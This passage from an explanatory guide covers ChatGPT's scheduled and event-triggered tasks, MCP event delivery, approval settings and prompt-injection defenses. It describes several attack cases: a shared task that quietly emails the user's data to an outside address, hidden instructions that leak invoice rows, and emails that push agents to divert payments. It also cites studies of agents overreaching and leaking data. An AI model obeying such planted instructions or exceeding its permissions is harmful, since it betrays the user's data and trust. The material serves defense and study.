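| One run per message, the rest wait | 30 | The last ten messages wait three hours |
| One run per message, the rest dropped | 30 | 70 messages get no run |
| Groups of four | 25 | All messages get a run in the first hour |
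| Groups of ten | 10 | All messages get a run in the first hour |

In groups of four, 100 messages need 25 runs, which leaves 5 for other tasks. Groups of three would need 34 runs, more than the 30 available.

If the leftover messages waited, 30 would be an hour late, 30 two hours late and 10 three hours late. The average delay across all 100 messages would be 72 minutes. An hourly monitoring task would pick up the whole burst in one run, after 30 minutes on average. Without grouping, the trigger could be slower than the hourly check it was meant to improve on, during a burst, when someone most wants to know what is going on.

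All event-triggered tasks share the limit, so a burst of events in one app can use up the runs that a task in another app needs. If the parent waiting for the swimming school's email also had a task watching that Slack channel, there might be no run left for the email until the next hour. It is safer to use triggers for rare, urgent events and an hourly task for busy channels. If a repository has an automated tool that opens dozens of pull requests at a time to update outside code, it would help to exclude them, provided the Condition field allows it.

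If a task answers its own messages, the same limit stops the loop after 30 runs in an hour. But those runs would also use up that hour's allowance for every other trigger.

### Triggers from other apps

Since September 29, 2026, developers of other apps have been able to supply their own events through MCP, so OpenAI doesn't have to design each trigger. OpenAI uses the term "automation" for the work that such an event starts. As with the original triggers, the user describes what to follow and what ChatGPT should do with a matching update. The connected account must have access to the event and any information the task uses.

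The announcement doesn't name any plugins, plans or limits. As of November, OpenAI's help article still described event-triggered tasks as responding to Gmail, Slack or GitHub, and it warned that installing a plugin does not make every event available. It didn't specify whether automations from other apps count toward the limit of 30 runs an hour, but they do if OpenAI treats them as event-triggered tasks, which seems likely.

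A user can therefore connect an app without being able to use it as a trigger. On October 27, for example, OpenAI let people on all plans connect iCloud Mail to ChatGPT. It announced that they could search their emails but did not mention starting a task when one arrives. Unless ChatGPT offers such a trigger, a subscriber who uses iCloud can set up an hourly check or forward the relevant emails to a Gmail account.

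#### Three ways to deliver an event

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the AI application is the client, and a program called a server connects it to a service such as an email provider. MCP's Tasks and Events Working Group wants servers to notify clients of new data through a standard mechanism, such as webhooks, so that clients don't have to poll for it or hold a connection open. Alexander proposed how to do this in a draft dated February 19, 2026. On April 9, Alexander posted the draft on GitHub for the group to discuss, in the pull request *Add Events design sketch proposal* (pja-ant, 2026). The version that MCP's maintainers later accepted may differ in its details.

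In the draft, a server first gives the client a list of its events. The entry for a new email includes the filters a subscriber can set, such as a pattern for the sender's address, and the data each event will contain. In Alexander's example, each event contains the message's sender, subject, time and identifier. If ChatGPT received such an event, it would still have to fetch the full email to summarize it.

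Each entry also lists how the server can deliver the event. The draft defines three methods (polling, push and webhooks) and doesn't require a server to support any particular one. If a client can't use any of the methods a server offers for an event, it can't subscribe to that event. This is one reason two apps that both support MCP events might not both work as triggers in ChatGPT.

With polling, the client requests new events at an interval the server recommends, which is 30 seconds for email in Alexander's example. Each request includes a cursor, a bookmark showing how far the client has got, much like Gmail's history number. Because the client keeps the cursor, the server doesn't have to store anything about the client between requests. If many events have built up, the server can send some of them and indicate that there are more, and the client then sends another request immediately.

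With push, the client opens a connection and keeps it open, and the server sends each event over it. Because a broken connection looks like an idle one, the server also sends a short signal at least every 30 seconds. If the client receives nothing for about a minute, it reconnects and sends its last cursor so the server can resume from there.

Alexander intended webhooks for remote servers where a permanent connection or frequent polling would be impractical. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which of these three methods ChatGPT supports.

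Whether it uses polling or webhooks, the client calls the language model only when an event arrives, and this affects the cost more than the choice between the two methods. Polling every 30 seconds means 2,880 requests a day and an average delay of 15 seconds, but on a day without events the model doesn't run. ChatGPT's hourly check runs the model 24 times on such a day and has an average delay of 30 minutes. Most of the waste in an hourly check comes from using a model to find out that nothing has happened. The SentinelBench results fit this, since GPT-5.4's median cost per ten-minute task was about a fifth as much when an ordinary program watched the page for it.

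However, an ordinary program can't take over every monitoring task. If the user wants to hear about "good news on the merger", a model still has to read the text at some point.

#### Signatures and renewals

Anyone who discovers a webhook's address could send it a fake event. Alexander's draft therefore has the server sign each delivery. When the client subscribes, the server creates a secret and shares it with the client. For each event, it computes

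signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, timestamp + "." + body)

where the body is the event data and HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function whose result nobody can feasibly work out without the secret. The receiver does the same calculation and rejects the delivery if the results differ. It should also reject deliveries that are more than five minutes old, which stops an attacker from recording a genuine one and sending it again the next day.

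The signature proves that the event came from the right server and wasn't changed on the way, but whoever wrote the email or message that triggered it may still have bad intentions. According to the draft, developers should treat event data as untrusted.

Genuine deliveries can also arrive twice. If the receiver doesn't confirm that it has accepted an event, the server sends it again, waiting longer after each failure. If only the confirmation was lost, the receiver gets a second copy. Each event has an identifier so that the receiver can discard repeats. Without this step, ChatGPT could draft two replies to the same email. Retries can also put events out of order. For instance, the event for closing a pull request could arrive before the event for opening it, so the receiver may have to sort events by their timestamps.

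Webhook subscriptions expire unless the client renews them. In Alexander's sample code, they last 30 minutes. Expiration stops the server from sending events indefinitely to a client that has crashed or no longer needs them. It also lets the server keep its list of subscriptions in memory, without a permanent database.

The drawback is that if the server restarts and loses that list, events stop until the client renews, which could take almost half an hour with a 30-minute limit. The client sends its last cursor when it renews. If the service keeps a history, as Gmail does, the server can then deliver the missed events, and the user's task runs late. Otherwise, those events are lost and the task never runs for them.

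Some servers may not recover missed events even when a history exists. Smithery, a platform for MCP servers, implemented an early version of the draft that supports only webhooks. This implementation requires renewals but can't resume from a cursor, so a new subscription always starts from the present. It is adequate for a task that comments on new messages in a discussion, where one lost message hardly matters. The swimming-school task depends on a single email, so it would need a server that can recover missed events.

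#### The current status of MCP events

MCP Events is now an official extension of the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's index lists the Specification Enhancement Proposal, SEP-3415, as "Final", with a creation date of October 5, 2026. OpenAI announced its support six days before that date, so it presumably worked from an earlier draft.

According to Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal is "Final" once more than half of the protocol's Core Maintainers have voted for it and its author has then supplied the specification text and completed a reference implementation. The proposal is then a fixed record of what the maintainers accepted, but the extension can still change. An extension moves from Experimental to Beta with its first accepted proposal and becomes Stable only with a second. The index lists one proposal for events, so the extension is very probably in Beta.

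Developers of a Beta extension may still make changes that break existing connections, although Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* says they should do so rarely and announce the changes first. A new version that breaks compatibility should also carry a revision label, and a client or server that doesn't recognize the label should leave the extension off. If an app's developer moved its server to the new version before OpenAI updated ChatGPT, triggers from that app could stop working until that update.

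To become Stable, the extension needs a test of whether software follows the specification, as well as a client and a server that work together and were built by different developers. ChatGPT could be that client. For now, someone who depends on a trigger from one of the newer apps could add a daily monitoring task for the same change. The extra task would count toward the plan's limit on active tasks, but the user would hear about the change within a day if the trigger failed.

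## What a task may do unattended, and how tasks are shared

A schedule or trigger only starts a run. What the run can do in Gmail, Slack or another connected app depends on the access the app's provider has granted and on ChatGPT's settings for when to ask the user.

A user who connects an account first signs in with the provider, whose consent screen lists the access ChatGPT wants, such as reading files or a calendar. If the user agrees, ChatGPT gets a token, a kind of digital key, and never sees the password. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), the token gives ChatGPT no access that the user doesn't have, and OpenAI keeps it out of the text the model reads. That makes it hard to trick the model into revealing the token.

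OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for when ChatGPT asks for approval. Under "Always ask", it needs approval even to read. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking but requires approval for any change. "Allow low-risk actions", the default unless another setting overrides it, also allows changes that OpenAI's system considers low-risk. "Allow all actions" lets ChatGPT do everything the app supports without asking. Users can't normally choose this setting for all their apps at once, but some individual apps and accounts offer it.

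OpenAI has not published a full list of low-risk actions. It says an action may need review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Its examples include sending a message, editing a file, changing sharing settings and buying something. OpenAI doesn't promise that ChatGPT will ask for approval before sending every message, so a user who wants to be asked each time can choose "Allow read actions".

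"Always ask" works poorly for unattended tasks, although it looks even safer. A task that checks an inbox at 3:00 would presumably pause before reading the first email and wait until morning for approval.

When a run reaches an action that needs approval, the task pauses and ChatGPT shows a card describing the app and the proposed action. The user can decline, allow the action once or, for some personal accounts, choose "Always allow". The card may also offer "Allow low-risk actions", which is easy to misread because it approves the current action and also lets ChatGPT take later low-risk actions through the same account without asking. Someone who had chosen a stricter setting could loosen it with one tap. ChatGPT can also refuse an action without showing a card.

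### A client's message in Slack

Suppose a freelance designer with a Plus subscription has a task that watches a Slack channel shared with a client. Its prompt is "When the client writes, read the recent messages, check my calendar and prepare a reply. If a date changes, update the calendar, then post the reply." On Tuesday evening the client asks for the final logo files on Thursday instead of Friday.

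| Step | Allow read actions | Allow low-risk actions (default) | Allow all actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the recent Slack messages | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Check the calendar for Thursday | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Write the draft in the task's conversation | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Move the deadline in the calendar | Stops | May stop | Proceeds |
| Post the reply in Slack | Stops | Probably stops | Proceeds |

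The default column is based on the assumption that ChatGPT treats reading ordinary messages and calendar entries as low-risk. OpenAI's safety protections can block an action even in the last column.

Writing the draft needs no approval because the text stays in ChatGPT. Saving it to the Drafts folder in Gmail would need approval because that creates a record in another service, even if nobody else can see it.

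On Wednesday morning the designer finds the card with the proposed reply. The reply may be out of date if the client wrote again overnight. OpenAI says the task pauses, which suggests a second message would not start another run while the first reply is waiting. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT later processes messages that arrive during the pause.

The designer could avoid the pause by writing the prompt to ask only for a draft, then posting the reply by hand. Copying the reply takes a few seconds, and the task stays ready for the next message. This is probably better for client work. OpenAI's August example also ends with a draft.

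### How carefully people review approvals

Each approval prompt gives the user a chance to stop a mistake, but it also holds up a task that was meant to run without them. OpenAI has moved toward fewer prompts during 2026. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested ChatGPT's chat mode in late May and early June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. It required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. In the forum post *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user complained of having to confirm every change to project records in Notion, a note-taking and planning app, despite approving them every time.

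The current settings address much of that complaint but create the opposite problem. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to either prompt users constantly or rely on automatic review that users can barely inspect or control. With "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT has moved some way toward automatic review.

How much safety users lose by seeing fewer prompts depends on how well they read them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

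Tests of actual behavior gave worse results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, though even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them because most requests are harmless. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

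Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss on these grounds, and one would expect it from people who have clicked "allow" dozens of times.

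Scheduled tasks mostly involve email, documents and purchases, and people did better with these, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of those seven. Some of these approvals were harmless, since 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Excluding that call, participants approved 32% of the overreaching actions, including reading private messages and recent bank transactions, each allowed by about a third of them.

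Another group in the same study saw only the ten actions a model had flagged for review, including all seven that went too far. This group approved 46% of the excessive actions, even though it had ten prompts to review rather than eighteen. ChatGPT's default works on a similar principle, so it will save users time but may not make them more attentive to the remaining prompts. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, mainly because most of the rules required asking the user, and participants then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

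The information shown in the prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user has told to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

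They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
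| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final gain, from the log to the organized version, may be partly chance, because each kind of prompt had only 20 reviewers. From OpenAI's description, ChatGPT's card seems closest to the first two rows. The user of a scheduled task is also in a worse position than someone watching an agent work, because the earlier steps happened while they were away. Opening the task's conversation before approving would help, particularly if the action sends a file. But the model's own summary is weak evidence of what it did, and Hossain and colleagues deliberately built their prompts from a separate record of the agent's actions.

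A rough calculation shows when a prompt is worth having. Let q be the probability that an action is harmful, c the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, H the cost of the harm and t the cost of the reviewer's time. The prompt pays for itself if

q × c × H > t.

Suppose one reply in 1,000 would cost the designer €500, perhaps by promising free work. If the designer catches 45% of such replies, as the volunteers did with the short prompt, each prompt saves 22.5 cents on average. Answering it takes 16 seconds, which costs about 13 cents at €30 an hour, so the prompt is worthwhile. If the designer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the prompt saves about 7 cents and isn't worthwhile. For an action that could cost €5,000, it is worthwhile even at the lower rate. This favors a few prompts for serious actions over many for trivial ones, as long as the system can tell them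 apart.

Too many prompts can also lead users to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt hadn't made the effect of the action clear. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm, but they are a reason to be wary of "Allow all actions" for a task that runs every night.

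### Websites that need a login

Many services, such as a local utility company, have no app for ChatGPT to connect to. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work can use their websites instead. In July it worked only on public websites, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, and the August 25 release added support for some websites that require a login.

The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the browser runs on a separate computer and keeps working when the user's devices are off. When it reaches a supported login page, it pauses, and a second model checks the page for signs of phishing. The user then types the username and password into a secure form, which sends them directly to the cloud browser. OpenAI says that the model can't see them and that ChatGPT doesn't store them.

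However, the cloud browser stays logged in after someone signs in to a website. It keeps the site's cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the visitor, so that later jobs can use the account until the session expires. Notebookcheck points out that such a cookie is enough to get into an account without the password or the second factor, so OpenAI's assurance about passwords covers less than it may seem to. Users can end a session by clearing the site's data under Settings > Cloud browser.

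A signed-in browser session can also give ChatGPT more access than a connected app. A provider can limit an app to reading, whereas in the browser ChatGPT can use whatever the website offers an ordinary customer. The main protection is then the confirmation that OpenAI promises before consequential actions. OpenAI recommends using a connected app where one can do the job.

OpenAI doesn't explicitly say whether scheduled tasks can use signed-in websites. Event-triggered tasks run in Work, which decides when to use the browser, so they probably can. But an unattended run could get stuck if the session has expired or if it needs a website the user hasn't approved, because ChatGPT asks by default before visiting each new site. Users can allow individual websites in advance, which is safer than choosing "Always allow" for all websites, a setting OpenAI advises against.

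MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, published the day after the release, reports that logging in failed completely in Safari on a Mac. On an iPhone, it worked for a site with a simple login, and for another after the reviewer took over to solve several CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Both sessions then worked from the Mac too. Nobody would have been there to solve the puzzles during a scheduled run, so it is best to sign in during an ordinary conversation first.

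### Rules for organizations

Administrators can set limits that members can't override by approving an action. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate controls for who may use an app, which actions the app can take and when ChatGPT must ask for approval. If an administrator allowed Slack but turned off posting, a member's task could read the client's message and draft a reply but couldn't post it.

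Enterprise administrators can also restrict the details of an action. In examples from OpenAI's whitepaper, ChatGPT can send email only to approved domains, or fetch GitHub issues only from the organization's own repositories. For unattended work, these limits are a better safeguard than approval prompts because they don't depend on anyone's attention. Members of managed workspaces also don't get the "Always allow" button for app actions.

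In healthcare workspaces, OpenAI bans using event-triggered tasks for protected health information, even if an administrator has turned the tasks on. US privacy law requires a contract, called a Business Associate Agreement, when an outside company handles such data for a healthcare provider, and OpenAI's agreement doesn't cover these tasks.

The ban is easy to break by accident. If a clinic set a task to watch its appointments inbox, a patient's email about a symptom would start a run before anyone read it. Telling ChatGPT in the prompt to ignore medical details wouldn't help, because it would have to process the email to find them. An inbox that receives only invoices for office supplies would be a better choice. Administrators may see a warning about health information when they enable an app, but accepting it doesn't extend the agreement.

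OpenAI excludes event-triggered tasks from FedRAMP workspaces, which follow the US government's security program for cloud services. Administrators of these workspaces cannot enable the tasks.

Eligible Enterprise and Edu organizations can retrieve records of their members' activity, including scheduled tasks, through OpenAI's Compliance API. The records omit shared task links and the saved copies of instructions behind them. An investigator might therefore find a task but not the version a colleague opened, which could differ if the creator has since edited the task. Business workspaces don't have the compliance platform. Data exports from personal accounts omit the scheduled tasks as well, so anyone who wants to preserve a prompt needs to keep a separate copy.

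### What a shared link contains

To share a task, its creator opens the Scheduled page, selects Share from the task's menu, checks the details and copies a link. This works for active and paused tasks, but not completed ones. Recipients can't schedule a task that runs only on the creator's computer.

The link leads to a snapshot, a saved copy of the task's title, instructions, schedule and original time zone. A recipient's copy may also keep the creator's choice of mode or model. The snapshot leaves out the creator's name, chat history, earlier results, saved memories, custom instructions and files, as well as any data or credentials from connected apps. A task that relies on any of these may not work for someone else. For example, "Send me the scores of my teams" is enough for a creator whose teams ChatGPT remembers, but the recipient has to add the team names.

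Anyone with the link can view a task shared from a personal account, but only a workspace's members can open links shared from that workspace. Members of a Business or Enterprise workspace can view a task shared from a personal account but can't schedule it in the workspace.

A shared task's title may appear in the link preview when someone pastes the link into a group chat, and anyone who can open the link can read the full instructions. A title like "Remind me to take my antidepressant" could reveal the creator's medication even to people who never open the link. OpenAI warns users to keep health information, financial details and passwords out of both the title and the instructions.

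The link shows a snapshot of the task, so later edits don't appear until the creator returns to the Share dialog and selects Copy link again. This updates the existing link, which is convenient for corrections. But if someone has already checked the task and recommended the link in a forum, the same link could later lead to different instructions.

When a recipient schedules a copy of a shared task, the copy is a separate task in their own account. Deleting the shared link stops others from opening the task or scheduling new copies, but the original and any existing copies keep running. If the task is faulty, its creator can only ask recipients to correct or delete their copies. Deleting the original task's conversation doesn't remove the link. OpenAI tells users to delete the link separately, and to do so before closing their account.

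Since September 29, Enterprise workspaces have also had team tasks, which let authorized colleagues see the same results and edit one set of instructions, so a correction reaches everyone. Teams can also use a shared app connection, and the connected account then determines what the task can access. OpenAI says this spares each member from connecting the same app. But the task's results could include information that some members couldn't open through their own accounts, so administrators need to consider what the whole team should see when choosing the shared account.

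### Scheduling a stranger's instructions

A recipient's copy runs with the recipient's own permissions and connected apps, so sharing a task doesn't give anyone else access to the creator's inbox. But the recipient's assistant, which can read their email, follows instructions written by someone else, possibly a stranger.

Suppose a user receives a link to a task called "Weekly subscription check". The instructions tell ChatGPT to search Gmail for receipts, list what the user pays for and suggest what to cancel. A sentence near the end tells it to email the full list to an address "for price comparison". Once the user schedules the task, that sentence is part of their own saved prompt. Because the user has adopted the text, this differs from prompt injection, in which a model mistakes outside text for its user's instructions. Safeguards that look for commands hidden in emails and web pages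 may therefore miss it.

Under the default setting, ChatGPT should probably ask before sending that email. But the approval card would appear days after the recipient had skimmed the instructions, and a request to "send the subscription summary" would look like a normal part of the task. A recipient who had chosen "Always allow" for Gmail might not see a card.

Some harmful instructions need no approval because they only require ChatGPT to read information and write to the user's own conversation. A shared shopping task could tell ChatGPT to favor one store, and a daily inbox summary could tell it to leave out security alerts from the bank. App permissions control what ChatGPT does in other services, so they don't affect whether a summary is honest.

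Before scheduling a copy, the recipient can review the snapshot and edit the task under "Shared with you". An event-triggered task also requires access to Work and the recipient's own connection to the app. OpenAI doesn't mention checking shared instructions for harmful content or listing the actions a task is likely to take. The link also omits the creator's name, so the recipient has little to judge the task by except its text and who sent the link.

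It is therefore worth reading the instructions to the end and removing any email address, web link or order to ignore certain messages that the task doesn't clearly need. Before scheduling the task, the recipient can also set the app to "Allow read actions", paste the edited prompt into an ordinary chat and watch it run once. If ChatGPT then asks for permission to send an email during the subscription check, the recipient will be present and can ask why.

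## When an incoming message carries hostile instructions

A stranger can use prompt injection to give instructions to someone else's ChatGPT without sharing a task, for example by putting the instructions in an email that a task will read. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes prompt injection as a third party's attempt to mislead an AI system into following malicious instructions or revealing sensitive information. Web pages, files and comments on code can also contain such instructions.

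Hostile instructions can work because the saved prompt and the email both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which parts to obey. This is usually easy. For example, "Please pay within 14 days" on an invoice is information for the user, not an order to ChatGPT. But a hostile email is written to blur that difference. Event triggers don't remove the problem. Alexander's draft for MCP events warns that event content carries the same injection risks as other tool output.

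### What a trigger gives the sender

Suppose a user has two tasks on the same Gmail account, one that summarizes the day's email at 7:00 each morning and one that answers each new message as it arrives. A hostile email can reach both, but with the second task the sender also decides when the run starts. An email sent at 3:00 a.m. starts a run while the user is asleep. With the daily task, a user who is still up might notice and delete the email before the 7:00 run.

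If one wording fails, the sender can also try another a few minutes later, up to the daily limit of 720 runs. They can do harm without any injection by sending enough matching emails to use up the hour's runs.

The daily task is riskier in one respect, because the model may already have the rest of the day's mail, with all its private information, in context when it reads the hostile email. A triggered run can start with a single email if the prompt doesn't ask for more, so a narrow triggered task may be safer than a broad daily one.

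### Filters, read-only access and approvals

A sender filter allows only one sender to start a run. A subject filter gives much less protection, because anyone can write "registration" in a subject line. For the parent waiting to hear from the swimming school, filtering by sender is therefore safer as well as more reliable. A hostile message could still get through if someone takes over the school's email account, or if the school forwards a message written by somebody else.

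The filter also controls only what starts the run. If the prompt tells ChatGPT to search the inbox for earlier emails on the same subject, the run may read a hostile message that could not have triggered it. OpenAI lets Enterprise administrators prevent this by limiting email searches to approved senders. People with personal accounts can only keep the prompt narrow.

Read-only access prevents a hijacked run from sending, changing or deleting anything in the connected app, but the run could still leak data if it can also browse the web. For example, a task with read-only access to Gmail could put information from an email in a web address, and opening that address would send the information to whoever runs the site. The run could also give the user a misleading summary, just as a harmful shared task could.

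Approvals make the timing of an attack less useful, because an email the attacker wants sent at 3:00 a.m. has to wait until the user wakes up. But approvals still depend on the user noticing that something is wrong, and people in the studies of approval prompts often didn't.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) argues that the danger comes from a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that may contain hostile instructions, and a way to send data back to the attacker. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them prevents the theft.

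Here is how the argument applies to three event-triggered tasks:

| Task | Who can supply hostile text | Private data within reach | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers every new Gmail message | Anyone who knows the address | The inbox | The reply, or another email |
| Checks the calendar and answers a client in Slack | Channel members, or anyone whose text they paste | The calendar and recent messages | The reply, which the client can read |
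| Comments on pull requests in a public GitHub repository | Anyone who can open or comment on one | Any private repositories the user has authorized | A public comment |

The Gmail task has all three elements in a single app, and it needs two of them to read email from strangers and reply. The easiest one to remove is the ability to send information out. If the task only writes drafts in its own conversation, the user can read each one before sending it.

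The Slack task could reveal private information even though only members can post in the channel, because the client is a member and reads the answers. A message asking why the designer is busy on Thursday, even an innocent one, could lead the task to reveal another client's name from the calendar. Giving the task a calendar that shows only when the designer is free would help.

For the GitHub task, it's probably best to authorize only the public repository, so that a run hijacked by a comment has no private data to leak. This works only if the run can't reach the user's other connected apps. OpenAI doesn't describe a way to limit a single task to certain apps, so someone with sensitive email might prefer not to connect it to the ChatGPT account that runs the task.

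The argument covers data theft but not every kind of harm. A task that summarizes pull requests for a manager might have no access to private data and no way to send anything, yet hidden text could still make the model describe a dangerous change as routine. The manager would then approve the change based on the summary.

### How OpenAI defends against injection

OpenAI's first defense is to train its models to prioritize instructions from OpenAI and developers over text in documents. The training uses many artificial examples of malicious instructions that are disguised or placed in credible content. An automated attacker called GPT-Red also writes attacks for the models to practice against. The models have to keep doing legitimate work during this training, because a model that ignored everything in an email couldn't answer it.

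A second set of protections is meant to prevent data leaks if the model follows hostile instructions. OpenAI blocks links to untrusted destinations, asks for approval before consequential actions, and monitors browsing and app activity for anything unusual. OpenAI says in its whitepaper that such monitors and tools can mitigate AgentFlayer, a publicized attack that could make models leak sensitive data.

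OpenAI also gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released on September 3, describes tests of this policy in simulated workplaces. The tasks involved ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but always had a safe solution. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the policy reduced the share of runs with an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, from 19.7% to 7.2%. For GPT-6 Astra, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data disclosure didn't improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it), so the policy seems to add little protection against leaks for the newer model.

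#### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has an optional setting called Lockdown Mode for people who want stricter protection. It began rolling the setting out to personal accounts, including free ones, in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. For example, ChatGPT can read only saved copies of web pages, without contacting the sites. The setting also restricts images from the web and turns off deep research and agent mode. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes in connected apps when these conflict with its protections.

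This would disable most of the feature described so far. OpenAI doesn't mention scheduled tasks on the page, but event-triggered tasks run in Work and need live access to an app, so they very probably stop working. A morning news briefing might still run, but it could deliver old news from saved pages.

In managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps members can use in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid actions that make changes an attacker might see, even in trusted apps. Commenting in a public GitHub repository is one such action. Posting in a Slack channel that only colleagues can read is less risky. Reading from a trusted app is even less risky, although it can supply data that an attacker then extracts another way.

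Hostile text can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI says that instructions hidden in a saved web page or an uploaded file can make an answer wrong, and that data could still leak through enabled apps or new techniques.

### How often injections succeed

The success rate of attacks has fallen quickly in OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-Red hides malicious instructions in material that an agent receives through its tools. In results updated on August 3, three weeks before OpenAI released event-triggered tasks, the attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against the smaller Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A month later, the rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%.

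Not every task gets that protection, because plans and settings affect which model runs it. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports an October figure from OpenAI, which implies that attacks succeed 2.87% of the time against GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra. If the two results are comparable, attacks work almost 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra. Cross's article is a secondary source, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain.

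GPT-Red also helps train the models it tests, so they might resist its style of attack better than others. The security company Gray Swan instead tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from public contests, in which the agents wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's test.

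*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people tried to manipulate agents without the user noticing. They made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are now old, but none of the 13 withstood every attack.

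Attacks succeed much more often in other tests. In *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 40 tasks, attacks compromised the agent in an average of 19.6% of attacked runs as judged by another model, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5 Nano. More capable models aren't always safer, perhaps partly because weak models sometimes fail to carry out the attacker's instructions too.

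Rates from different tests are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another Gray Swan test, which replays 85 real agent sessions and inserts an attack partway through. The report warns against using the results to compare models because Gray Swan had trained the attacking system against Claude models. The test inserts attacks only in places that any malicious person could reasonably reach and that can hold text of any length. An email inbox meets both conditions.

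#### A test with 50,000 emails

The test closest to an email task involves dots, agents that OpenAI introduced in September. They run on GPT-6 Astra and keep working between conversations. OpenAI simulated 100 inboxes and sent each one 500 emails, including 166 attacks by GPT-Red under realistic sender names. The attacks were meant to get dots to reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. GPT-Red had information about the agent's task, tools and confirmation policy, which is more than most real attackers would have. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots often flagged suspicious requests and asked the user about them.

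In a second version, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email based on the agent's responses and actions. None of its 2,638 attempts succeeded. OpenAI also gave dots 151 tasks with misleading notifications that encouraged them to jump to conclusions or act without permission, and found no misbehavior.

These are very good results, but human testers had somewhat more success than GPT-Red. They impersonated coworkers, marketplace websites and other agents. Dots resisted hidden instructions and harmful attachments, and every attempt to send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address failed. But the testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says some vulnerabilities remain, but that exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation and either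 a very permissive prompt or advanced techniques across several services.

Scheduled tasks might do worse than dots, which have their own confirmation policy, or better if they have fewer tools and a narrower job. The results date from September, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to get around a model's restrictions, and adjusted the models in response. Resistance to injections may not change with resistance to jailbreaks, but this is a reason not to assume that every new model is more robust.

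### From one attempt to hundreds of messages

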